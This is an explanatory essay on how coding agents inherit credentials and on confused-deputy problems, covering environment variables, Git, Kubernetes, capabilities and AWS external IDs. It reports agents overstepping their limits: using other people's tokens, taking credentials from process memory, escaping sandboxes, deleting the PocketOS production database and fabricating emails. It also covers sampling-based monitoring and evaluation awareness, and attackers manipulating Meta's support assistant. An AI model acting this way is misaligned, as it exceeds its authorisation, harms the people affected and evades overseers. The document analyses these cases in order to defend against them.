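A coding agent on a laptop usually has no attached cloud identity. Its authority comes from the developer who starts it. When one program starts another on Unix, the new process normally runs under the same user account and receives a copy of the parent's environment variables. The user account determines which files the new process can open, including credential files. The variables may contain keys, or settings that determine which stored credential a library uses.

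A child process receives a copy of its parent's environment variables when it starts. Suppose a developer has two terminal windows open, one with production keys loaded. An agent she starts in that window inherits the keys, as does each command the agent runs, but an agent she starts in the other window does not. She may choose the window only because it is already in the right folder.

The inheritance continues down the chain of processes. The agent starts a shell, the shell starts a Python script, and the script loads a cloud library that finds the keys. A tool server on the laptop is a child process too. Some MCP client libraries pass it only a few environment variables, such as the home directory and the search path for programs. But the server still runs under the developer's account, so it can usually open the same credential files she can.

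Hegelich and colleagues contrast this with Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program has no access unless someone grants it. Unix process inheritance has long done the reverse, which is useful because a developer who runs a test or a compiler wants it to find her files and settings without her having to list them. She also has at least some idea of what an ordinary tool will do with them.

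A process inherits more than credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) also lists network access and the ability to trigger workflows as authority that cloud-hosted agents take from their environment. Some internal services accept any request from the company's network. An agent that reaches one of them may be able to act without presenting a credential, and the service's log may show only a network address as the source.

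A parent process can pass on only some of its environment variables. OpenAI's coding agent Codex at first gave the commands it ran only a minimal set, but a later version passed the full environment by default. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a user can start from an empty or reduced set, and a filter can remove variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter catches the two variables that hold an AWS access key, but misses `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` and `AWS_PROFILE`, which only point to credentials stored elsewhere.

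Filtering can even change the principal. If the filter removes restricted AWS keys that an administrator set for a job, the library keeps looking for credentials and may use the developer's default profile or the machine's role. A user who turns on such a filter should therefore also specify which credential the agent's commands should use.

An allowlist of environment variables is safer than a filter for suspicious names because it also withholds variables that nobody thought about. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* describes this approach in a program that starts and coordinates coding agents. Without the allowlist, every agent would receive the coordinator's whole environment, including database addresses and all the API keys its operator had loaded. The cloud version of Codex goes further. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the secrets a user configures are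 available during setup and removed before the agent starts. The agent can then use software that the setup downloaded with a password, but it can't use the password for a later download.

### Stored Git logins and the selected cluster

Git, the version control program most developers use, is an everyday example of inherited authority. When a developer first sends code to a hosting service, Git prompts for a login and can pass it to a credential helper, which keeps it in a file or in the operating system's password store. After that, Git gets the login from the helper without prompting. If an agent runs `git push` under the developer's account, Git uses the developer's stored login in the same way.

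By default, Git looks up a web login by host name, not by repository, so one stored login works for every repository its owner can reach on that host. An agent that a developer starts to fix a small documentation project may inherit a login that also lets it change the company's main product. If the developer has personal and work accounts on the same host, Git's credential helper may supply the wrong one.

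Git takes the author name and email address on a change from its settings, which anyone can edit. The hosting service uses the login to identify the account that sent the code. The author name therefore doesn't show which account was used. An organisation could give its agent a distinctive author name, see it on every change and conclude that the agent has its own identity, even though the agent sends all its work through a developer's account.

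The Kubernetes equivalent is a setting called the current context. The command-line tool kubectl reads a configuration file with one or more contexts, each combining a cluster, a user and optionally a namespace. A command that doesn't specify a context uses the current one. Like cloud credentials that also determine an account, this setting controls both which user a command acts as and where it acts.

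The marker is in the file, so it applies to every terminal that reads that file. Suppose an agent is restarting faulty services in staging while the developer investigates a problem in another window. If she switches the current context to production, the agent's next command goes to production with her production login, even though the agent's environment variables and instructions haven't changed. Similarly, if the agent switches contexts and the developer doesn't notice, her next command can go to the wrong environment.

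A pod often has no kubeconfig file, in which case kubectl uses the service account token that Kubernetes placed in the container. If a team tests an agent on a laptop and then moves it into the cluster, the agent can thus switch from the developer's identity to the pod's without any change to its commands.

### Three coding agents compared with an operating system

In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues examined how coding agents handle authority among their own parts. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. They found no counterpart for 65 and only a weaker form of 26, where protection depended on the model's cooperation or on an incomplete check. Another 14 worked differently, and 11 carried over essentially unchanged.

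None of the eight mechanisms for identity and privilege was among those 11. An operating system can run a web server and a text editor under different accounts, but the agents that Li and colleagues studied have no principal of their own. The user's request, the contents of a file and a tool's output can all lead to actions with the user's full authority.

The count of 65 gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. The researchers counted a mechanism as missing when they found no counterpart, which doesn't mean that none can exist. They assigned 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysing documentation and design. A developer can also supply some protections from outside, for example by running the whole agent under a separate operating-system account. The agent would then run as a different principal from the developer, although its parts would still share that principal.

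Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sixteen results matched their analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from "missing" to "weakened". Each run used a new container without internet access. The researchers connected all three products to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and ran them without a person present, so the results are especially relevant to unattended agents.

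In one experiment, a main agent started a sub-agent, which tried to write a file outside the project folder. The researchers repeated this five times for each of three products in each of three permission settings. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write the file if and only if the main agent could.

Five runs per combination are few. If all n runs agree, the lower end of the 95% interval that the researchers used is

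n / (n + 1.96²),

which gives about 57% for n = 5. Treating all 45 runs as one sample would raise it to 92%, but that assumes the products and settings behave alike. Li and colleagues claim only that they saw no exception. The bigger limitation is that they tested file access, not cloud permissions. A sub-agent that runs commands on the same machine under the same account would normally reach the same cloud credentials, but that follows from how processes work and not from this experiment.

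The result is partly reassuring because no sub-agent gained access that its parent lacked, but none received less access either. If the nightly clean-up agent started a sub-agent only to read volume labels, the sub-agent could probably delete the volumes too. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Claude Code's documentation describes sub-agents as having independent permissions. Perhaps the documentation refers to what a developer can configure, while the experiment shows the default behaviour.

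In another experiment, a process running under any of the three products could read the environment variables of another process that belonged to the same user, including API keys. The researchers then asked each agent to read such a secret in five runs. Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five and Claude Code's in four, while Gemini CLI's always masked the value. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, not to any barrier in the software. All three products used the same model, so each product's instructions and tools probably influenced that behaviour.

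Filtering the variables a process inherits does not always keep a credential from it. For example, a coding agent may withhold a database password from its shell commands and give it only to the tool server that needs it. If the server and the shell run under the same account on the same system, a shell command may still be able to read the password from the server's environment.

Separate containers can keep an agent from reading a tool server's credentials. *Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that runs each tool server in its own container, with its own files and processes, and supplies a secret only to the container that needs it. If a server holds a database password, the agent can still use some of the password's authority by asking the server to query the database, but it can't read the password from the server's environment and use it in its own commands.

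## Agents that find and use a credential nobody gave them

Some agents have found credentials and used them without being told to, usually after a missing login or a refused request blocked their task. In 2026, Anthropic described two such cases from its staff's use of a new model, and a small software company temporarily lost its production database in a third.

### How an agent's search differs from a library's

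A cloud library chooses a credential before it sends a request. If the service refuses the request, the library returns the error to the program without searching its list again for a credential with more permissions, and an ordinary script stops there.

An agent receives the same error as text and chooses its next step. It can report the problem and stop, but it can also read configuration files, list the profiles on the machine or repeat the command under another profile. An administrator with enough patience can work out which credential a library will find, but not which one an agent will find, because no published list limits where the agent looks.

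The two searches also end differently. Let P(c) be the set of actions that credential c permits, and let a be the action the agent wants to carry out. The library stops at the first credential that exists, whatever P(c) contains. An agent that keeps trying after each refusal stops at the first credential for which

a ∈ P(c).

If a library picks up a credential with too few permissions, the job fails and the data is unchanged. An agent that tries one credential after another will keep going until it gives up or finds one that permits what the service has just refused. In the nightly clean-up, if the service refused staging-cleaner, such an agent would be more likely to end up using the developer's production login, because that login has more permissions.

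Some searching for credentials is legitimate. A project's instructions may give the location of the test database password, and a developer would expect the agent to look there. Legitimacy depends on whether someone entitled to share the credential made it available for this kind of task. The agent's ability to read the file doesn't show that anyone did, and organisations seldom write down which credentials are meant for which tasks.

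### Two tokens at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how late versions of the model behaved when the company's staff used them for everyday work. In one case, a user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system instead of asking the user to log in, and found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there. According to Anthropic, the model used the token despite being aware that it belonged to a different user.

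The user wanted a pull request and may well have been entitled to open one, so the action was ordinary. But GitHub would have attributed the pull request to the token's owner, who had nothing to do with it. A reviewer could later have taken questions to the wrong person, or trusted the change because of the name on it.

In the other case, the model needed information from Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for searching it. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running. It used the token to post its question from its user's account to a question-answering bot in a public channel.

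This case is less clear-cut, because somebody had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that machine. The token belonged to the user, and the question served the user's task. One could argue that the user had in effect lent the model everything on the computer. But permission to use someone's computer isn't normally permission to speak in their name, and colleagues in the channel had no obvious way to tell that a program had written the message. Few people would have objected if the model had read the same information without posting anything.

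Staff also saw the model overstep in other ways. It used one internal tool for an unsupported purpose, which required it to set an environment variable whose name included the words `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`. An administrator who names a production key's file "production, do not use" should expect the label to help only some of the time.

### What a ten per cent sample can find

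These cases came from a pilot in which staff made hundreds of observations of all kinds. To find problems that nobody had reported, Anthropic also used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to monitor about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. Staff then analysed the flagged actions with help from a third model and found "occasional" further incidents, including aggressive acquisition of tokens and use of overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed, but nothing more serious.

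A sample of this size misses most short episodes. Suppose the sample includes each action independently with probability 0.1, and the monitor recognises a fraction d of the suspicious actions it sees. If an episode contains m suspicious actions, the monitor catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.1d)^m.

A monitor that makes no errors has a 27% chance of detecting an episode with three such actions, for example a search, a look inside a file and a request with the token. If the monitor recognises only half of these actions, the chance falls to 14%. The real figure could be lower still, because a request with a valid token looks normal if the monitor has no information about where the token came from.

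The monitoring shows that the token cases weren't isolated, but not how often they happened. Multiplying a count from the sample by ten would have given an estimate, but the cases were described only as "occasional", which could mean once in a hundred blocked tasks or once in a hundred thousand. The monitoring also reviewed actions that the model had already taken, so it couldn't have prevented the Slack message.

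### Where instructions helped and where they didn't

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent not to use credentials it wasn't given. Anthropic tested instructions on coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, where a model could admit defeat or cheat, for example by writing code that merely satisfied the tests. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases with minimal instructions and in 23% when the prompt asked it to report an unreasonable task instead. For Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 55% to 35%.

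Instructions failed in a second test, in which the model operated graphical programs by clicking and typing. The testers made the intended solution impossible and planted a shortcut that the user would obviously not want the model to take. Some shortcuts were hidden programming interfaces, and others were credentials for getting past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the shortcuts.

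However, Opus 4.6 more often found workarounds of its own. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to label an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and the issue. The testers called this over-eagerness. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 kept doing it even when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) discouraged it.

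This result shows that an instruction which halves bad behaviour in one setting may do nothing in another. After the pilot, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the problem in coding, where prompting had worked. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 ignores instructions about credentials, because the planted credentials were in the part of the test where the model did slightly better than its predecessor. Anthropic charts the over-eagerness rates but doesn't report a separate rate for credentials.

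Agents seem to treat planted credentials differently from real ones, possibly because a credential left next to the resource it unlocks looks like a test, while a token misplaced on an internal system looks like an ordinary part of the job. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and its later system cards describe related behaviour without a measure for comparing it over time. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of its system card, the model searched for and obtained credentials for a messaging service, source control and Anthropic's own API. It took these from the memory of running programs, so removing credentials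 from files on disk would not have been enough to protect them.

*Overview*, from the same collection of summaries, reports a 0.8% rate of destructive actions by Mythos Preview, down from 25% two generations earlier. This rate doesn't measure how often agents use credentials nobody gave them. An agent can open a pull request with a colleague's token without destroying anything, and it can delete a database with a credential that someone properly gave it.

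Anthropic reported that its next model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware, while acting, that the actions were transgressive. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", which leaves open whether earlier ones persist.

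Anthropic reported that a group of unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. At 200 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% would allow for such an action in almost 2% of tasks. If only 2% of tasks left the agent blocked with a usable credential nearby, the published figure would be consistent with the agent using the credential nearly every time. It almost certainly didn't, but the example shows how little one can learn from a rate per completion about what an agent does when it is blocked.

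The missing rate is

tasks in which the agent used an unassigned credential ÷ tasks in which it was blocked and could reach one.

Calculating how often agents use credentials nobody gave them requires knowing how many times they could have done so. In everyday use, nobody can count these opportunities without recording refusals and knowing which credentials were on each machine. Testers can set the number of opportunities in a controlled test, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

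Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two products in November, and they share one underlying model. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model showed a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what a program can reach. An agent that escapes can reach more credentials, but it can use a key that is already inside the sandbox without escaping. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. Nobody can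 calculate from these figures how often Fable 5.2 uses a credential it wasn't given, or whether it does so less often than Opus 4.6.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

Some of the year's most serious cases of unauthorised access happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models got into real third-party systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The models were doing the exercise they were given, but against the wrong targets, so these cases are weaker evidence about ordinary work than the GitHub token case.

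A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a limited comparison between developers. AISI deliberately turned on internet access for a hacking exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

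The behaviour is therefore not confined to one developer's models. But the counts of 17 and 2 can't be compared as rates without the number of runs for each model, and none of these counts isolates the use of found credentials. No Google model appears among the 19 actions, but that means little unless AISI tested one on this exercise. AISI also acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Anthropic's models dominate the evidence partly because Anthropic describes its pilots in unusual detail, which would make a company that published less look better.

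### The PocketOS deletion

The GitHub and Slack cases seem to have done little harm. An agent running the same model, Opus 4.6, did more harm at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, was using the model in Cursor, a coding tool. He described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

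The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request, and Railway's interface deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

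Secondary accounts disagree about whose token it was, but Crane's and Railway's accounts agree. Crane writes that he created it himself to add and remove web domains for his services. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab likewise describes a token stored on the user's own machine. Unlike the GitHub token, this one belonged to someone connected to the task, since the agent was working for Crane's company, but nobody had provided it for that task.

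Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have limited the token's access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that each one has complete authority. Abdelwahab lists account tokens, workspace tokens, and tokens limited to one project and even to a single environment within it. Crane's token had the widest scope, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

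Railway's list contradicts Crane on environments, but he may be right about operations. A project token restricts where its holder can act, and Railway's description doesn't suggest that it restricts what the holder can do there. If Crane needed the token for production domains, the narrowest suitable one would have covered the production environment and might still have permitted the deletion. A token for staging alone would have stopped the agent, but Crane couldn't have used it for those domains. He needed a token that could only change domains. Of the options Abdelwahab describes, only OAuth, which Railway intends for third-party applications, offers such fine-grained permissions.

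The loss looked permanent at first, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

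Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that the old interface the agent called also deleted the backups, or at least made them look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, so accounts that end with the data gone are out of date. Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company extended the delay to requests sent by programs. An agent can still find a token and request a deletion, but the owner now has 48 hours to undo it.

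Railway also recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can be true only of calls the agent makes through the server. An agent with shell access and an old token on disk can bypass the server, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed the safer dashboard.

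When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this answer a confession, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) goes further and argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. That is slightly too strong, because the answer quoted a rule that matched Cursor's documented instructions, which suggests that the model had the rule in its context.

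The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so on a literal reading the agent hadn't broken that rule. Few people would accept this excuse from an employee, but it shows how hard it is to cover every harmful action with written rules. This is partly why Crane wants the limits built into tokens and interfaces.

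### Poor judgement or too much access

There are two obvious explanations for these cases. The model may have judged badly, or the people around it may have left too much authority within its reach. For a given task, the chance that an agent uses a credential nobody gave it is roughly

P(blocked) × P(credential within reach, if blocked) × P(agent uses it, if both).

Judgement affects the last factor and access the middle one. Bringing either close to zero would prevent the problem.

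There is a strong case that the model's judgement was at fault. In the GitHub case, it knew the token belonged to someone else, so better information about the token would not have helped. A careful person who found a colleague's token would normally have asked before using it. The findings about Mythos 5 also support this conclusion. In the coding test, changing only the instructions cut cheating by half, which shows that behaviour can vary a good deal while access stays the same.

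It is just as easy to blame the access the agents had. Each time, somebody had left a working credential where the agent could read it. Without it, the agent would have been blocked and could have reported that. At PocketOS, a token for managing domains could also destroy a database. If the token had lacked that permission, the agent would have shown the same bad judgement but received another error message.

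Narrower permissions would have made much less difference at Anthropic, however. A token that could only open pull requests in the right project would still have been enough for the agent, because that was what it was trying to do. The agent could also have posted that message with a Slack token limited to posting messages. Limiting a credential reduces the damage an agent can do with it, but the agent can still use it to act under the wrong name. To prevent that, the credential has to be out of the agent's reach.

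That is becoming harder, because what an agent can reach depends partly on its skill. Opus 4.6 used tokens that had been left exposed. Mythos Preview took credentials from running programs. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low severity. Removing stray keys from a disk would address the first behavior but perhaps not the other two.

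Restricting access is still the better place to start, because an administrator can search a machine for credentials, but nobody can list in advance what an agent will do after a refusal. Relying on the agent's judgement also requires that judgement to be sound on every run. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking the wrong key each time a service blocks it, and the same gap in its permissions blocks it every night for a month, it has about a 26% chance of taking the wrong key at least once. This assumes the nights are independent, which they may not be.

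The remaining factor, how often the agent is blocked, gets less attention. In the GitHub case, the model could have asked its user to log in. The clean-up agent has nobody to ask at two in the morning, so its only acceptable response to a refusal is to stop and leave a message. If the administrator reads the message the next day and adds the missing permission to staging-cleaner, the agent is blocked once instead of thirty times.

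## Confused deputies: the agent's own rights used for someone else

An agent that uses only its own credentials can still do damage if it carries out a request for something that it is allowed to do but the requester is not. Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s, when a compiler destroyed its owner's billing records.

### The compiler at Tymshare

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about the use of language features to a file in SYSX called STAT. To let it write that file, Hardy and his colleagues gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

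Tymshare's billing records were in that directory too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler's licence allowed it to write to BILL, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write files outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. The debugging code was correct when it was written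 and became wrong when the compiler got its licence, although nobody had changed the code.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then try to open BILL on the user's authority, and the system would refuse. But some applications needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protecting. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

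### Four conditions

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a definition. Let Priv(p) be the privileges of principal p, each a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U),
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),
3. U sends a request to D, and
4. as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

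The first two conditions are the same as in the salary example, and the last is about cause. If the compiler had wiped BILL because of its own bug while the user's program happened to be running, the first three conditions would hold, but the user's request would not have caused the loss.

Taken literally, this definition would also cover legitimate work, such as the compiler's entries in STAT. Gallo allows for such work, because a principal's privileges may include operations that it is entitled to cause but cannot perform itself, though someone still has to decide which operations those are. Tymshare's users were entitled to cause a new entry in the statistics, but not the loss of the bills.

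### A reference that carries its own permission

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT. The user would hand over a second capability for the debugging output instead of a file name, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it, and so could not hand one over. The compiler would need no list of sensitive files and would never have to work out whose authority applies, because each capability includes the authority to use its resource.

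In an ordinary file system, a program receives a file's name and the permission to use it separately. Miller and colleagues argue that deputies go wrong because of this separation, which lets one party supply the name while another supplies the permission. They call the alternative, in which the name and permission arrive together, "no designation without authority".

Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He reports that the company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, and that they performed excellently. He gives no measurements, but his argument about the compiler is valid without them.

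Miller and colleagues answer three of the objections critics have raised to capabilities. One is that capabilities and access lists are two views of the same thing. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, an access list stores a column and a capability list stores a row, so both seem to contain the same facts. Miller and colleagues reply that the table is a snapshot, which leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to resources. Tymshare's problem came from how the compiler referred to a file.

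Access granted through a capability can be revoked, contrary to another objection. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob her access to a resource. She can give him a capability to a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to the resource, and keep the switch that turns it off. Once she turns it off, Bob and anyone he shared the capability with still hold it, but it no longer gives them access.

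Most capability systems also prevent capabilities from spreading without limit, which critics had feared. Alice can pass something to Bob only if she already holds a capability to Bob, so two groups of programs with no connection between them can never acquire one by themselves. This limit doesn't hold in some systems where a capability is just a string of bits, because a program can pass it anywhere it can pass data. The exception matters for agents because cloud tokens and API keys are strings of this kind. A token limited to one storage bucket is as narrow as a capability, but an agent can still paste it into a file or a chat message.

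### Where capabilities stop helping

Capability researchers don't claim that their systems rule the problem out. In a July 2026 mailing-list thread, *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved it impossible to express this weakness in a capability system. William Leslie answered that expressing it is quite possible, since a deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Mark Miller added that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources, but that many normal deputies can't meet so severe a restriction. He thought most of those would be safe anyway, though this argument wouldn't prove it.

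Leslie's counterexample closely resembles an agent. The program around the model holds a table of tools, each with access to some resource, and the model picks one by name after reading the requester's text.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. For each memory location an attacker would like to change, the attacker either has no influence on its final contents or could have written those contents there directly.

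Capabilities meet this test when the attacker supplies the location, as Tymshare's user did. They can fail it when the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker supplies only the value. In one example, a privileged program copies a number from a place the attacker can write to into a place the attacker can't. The program uses the right capability for its proper purpose, but the attacker still decides what gets written there. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile text to a database. In another example, the attacker controls only a yes-or-no condition, and the program writes 41 or 42 depending on the condition.

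They prove that capabilities do stop every attack if privileged programs start with no sensitive capabilities, either in their code or in the memory they read. They concede that this restriction makes a language useless for almost all practical purposes, since a deputy exists to use authority that its clients lack.

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where values come from instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected place. The full version also tracks influence through conditions, and it prevents every attack in their small model language. But it also blocks some harmless programs, including two of the five among their examples. Some influence is also necessary. For example, a compiler that charges by the size of the source file has to let the user influence the bill. They therefore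 let a programmer exempt part of a program, which they call endorsing it, but this again requires someone to decide which influence is legitimate.

Gallo raises a different difficulty. A capability that arrives with a request settles what the deputy may do for that request. If the deputy keeps it and uses it later for somebody else, the old problem is back. Gallo proposes that authority should only ever shrink along a chain of steps. If Cᵢ is the authority available at step i, then

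Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ,

so no later step can use a privilege that was missing from C₀, the authority behind the original request. Each step must also prove which chain it belongs to. Gallo leaves the construction of that proof to separate work, so the paper specifies what a defence would have to guarantee without supplying one.

### One service, many customers

A cloud service that acts for many customers recreates Tymshare's situation. Suppose a company analyses other companies' spending on AWS. Each customer creates a role in its own AWS account, allows the analysis company to take on that role, and enters the role's identifier on the company's website. If one customer enters the identifier of a competitor's role instead, the analysis company requests that role, AWS grants the request because the competitor has allowed it, and the wrong customer gets a report on the competitor's spending. Like the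 name BILL, the identifier isn't secret, and knowing it shouldn't be enough to get the report.

AWS's remedy is the external ID. The analysis company assigns each customer a different ID and sends it whenever it requests a role on that customer's behalf. Under a condition set on the competitor's role, the company can use the role only if the request includes the competitor's ID. When the other customer enters the competitor's role, the company sends that customer's own ID, and AWS refuses the request.

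The external ID works because the company attaches it according to which customer is logged in, so it doesn't need to be secret. If customers could enter an ID themselves, one of them could enter a competitor's ID and role, and the protection would fail.

The deputy can also be one of AWS's own services. A logging service may write to storage buckets belonging to thousands of customers, and a bucket that allows the service without conditions accepts its writes no matter who requested them. The bucket's owner can add a condition on the source account, so that the bucket accepts the service only when it acts for that account. A narrower condition can name the resource behind the request. The AWS service fills in these details itself, so customers cannot change them through their requests.

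Both measures tie a request to an account or a resource, not to a person. The checks on the competitor's role and the bucket therefore treat two employees of the same customer alike, even if one of them shouldn't see the data. The owner also has to add the condition, because a role without one accepts the company's request whatever ID comes with it. External IDs also depend on the company keeping accurate records, because AWS can't detect whether the company has mixed up two customers.

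If the analysis company adds an agent that answers questions about spending, the external ID will keep the agent from opening the competitor's account on another customer's behalf. The ID won't help if an outsider has planted text in the customer's own records. The agent reads that text while working for the right customer, so it sends the right ID and gets the access it requests.

### Assistants that answer with their builder's access

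Inside a company, the deputy is often an assistant that a colleague built. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making such assistants, lets the builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, choose whether a tool uses the maker's credentials or those of the person chatting. Using the maker's credentials is convenient because users don't have to sign in to each system behind the assistant. But requests then reach those systems under the maker's identity, no matter who is chatting.

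Suppose a personnel manager builds an assistant that looks up how much leave employees have left. Its lookup tool takes an employee's name and reads the answer from a database that only her department can open. If the model fills in the name from the conversation, an employee who asks about a colleague may get an answer. The manager can instruct the model to discuss only the user's own leave, and it will probably comply most of the time. A safer design takes the name from the user's login and gives the model no way to change it. As with the external ID, the link between the request and the requester then doesn't depend on what the requester says.

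Maker credentials aren't always a mistake. An assistant that reads out the canteen menu from a file only its maker can open does no harm. Let A be everything the tool can be made to do or reveal, and E(u) everything that user u is entitled to have done or to know. Sharing the maker's access is safe if

A ⊆ E(u₁) ∩ E(u₂) ∩ … ∩ E(uₙ)

for all n people who can use the assistant. The right-hand side can only shrink when more people join. A manager might share her assistant with five colleagues in personnel, who may all see everyone's leave, and later open it to the whole company. Nothing in the assistant has changed, but it has become a confused deputy in much the same way as the compiler did. The left-hand side can grow as well. If she gets wider access to the database for some other project, a loosely written tool may gain it too.

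The database's log records the manager as the reader of every row, so an investigator would need the assistant's conversation records to find out who asked for the data.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta introduced a support assistant for the public that could resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers asked it to help with Instagram accounts that weren't theirs and to use an email address of their own. The system sent that address what they needed to reset the password. The attackers could then take over an account completely, unless it was protected by a second login step.

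Reuters reports that hackers seized the dormant Obama White House page and the accounts of the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. The true figure may be lower. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts that had no second login step, had their passwords reset through the tool and were probably entered by hackers, but the rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

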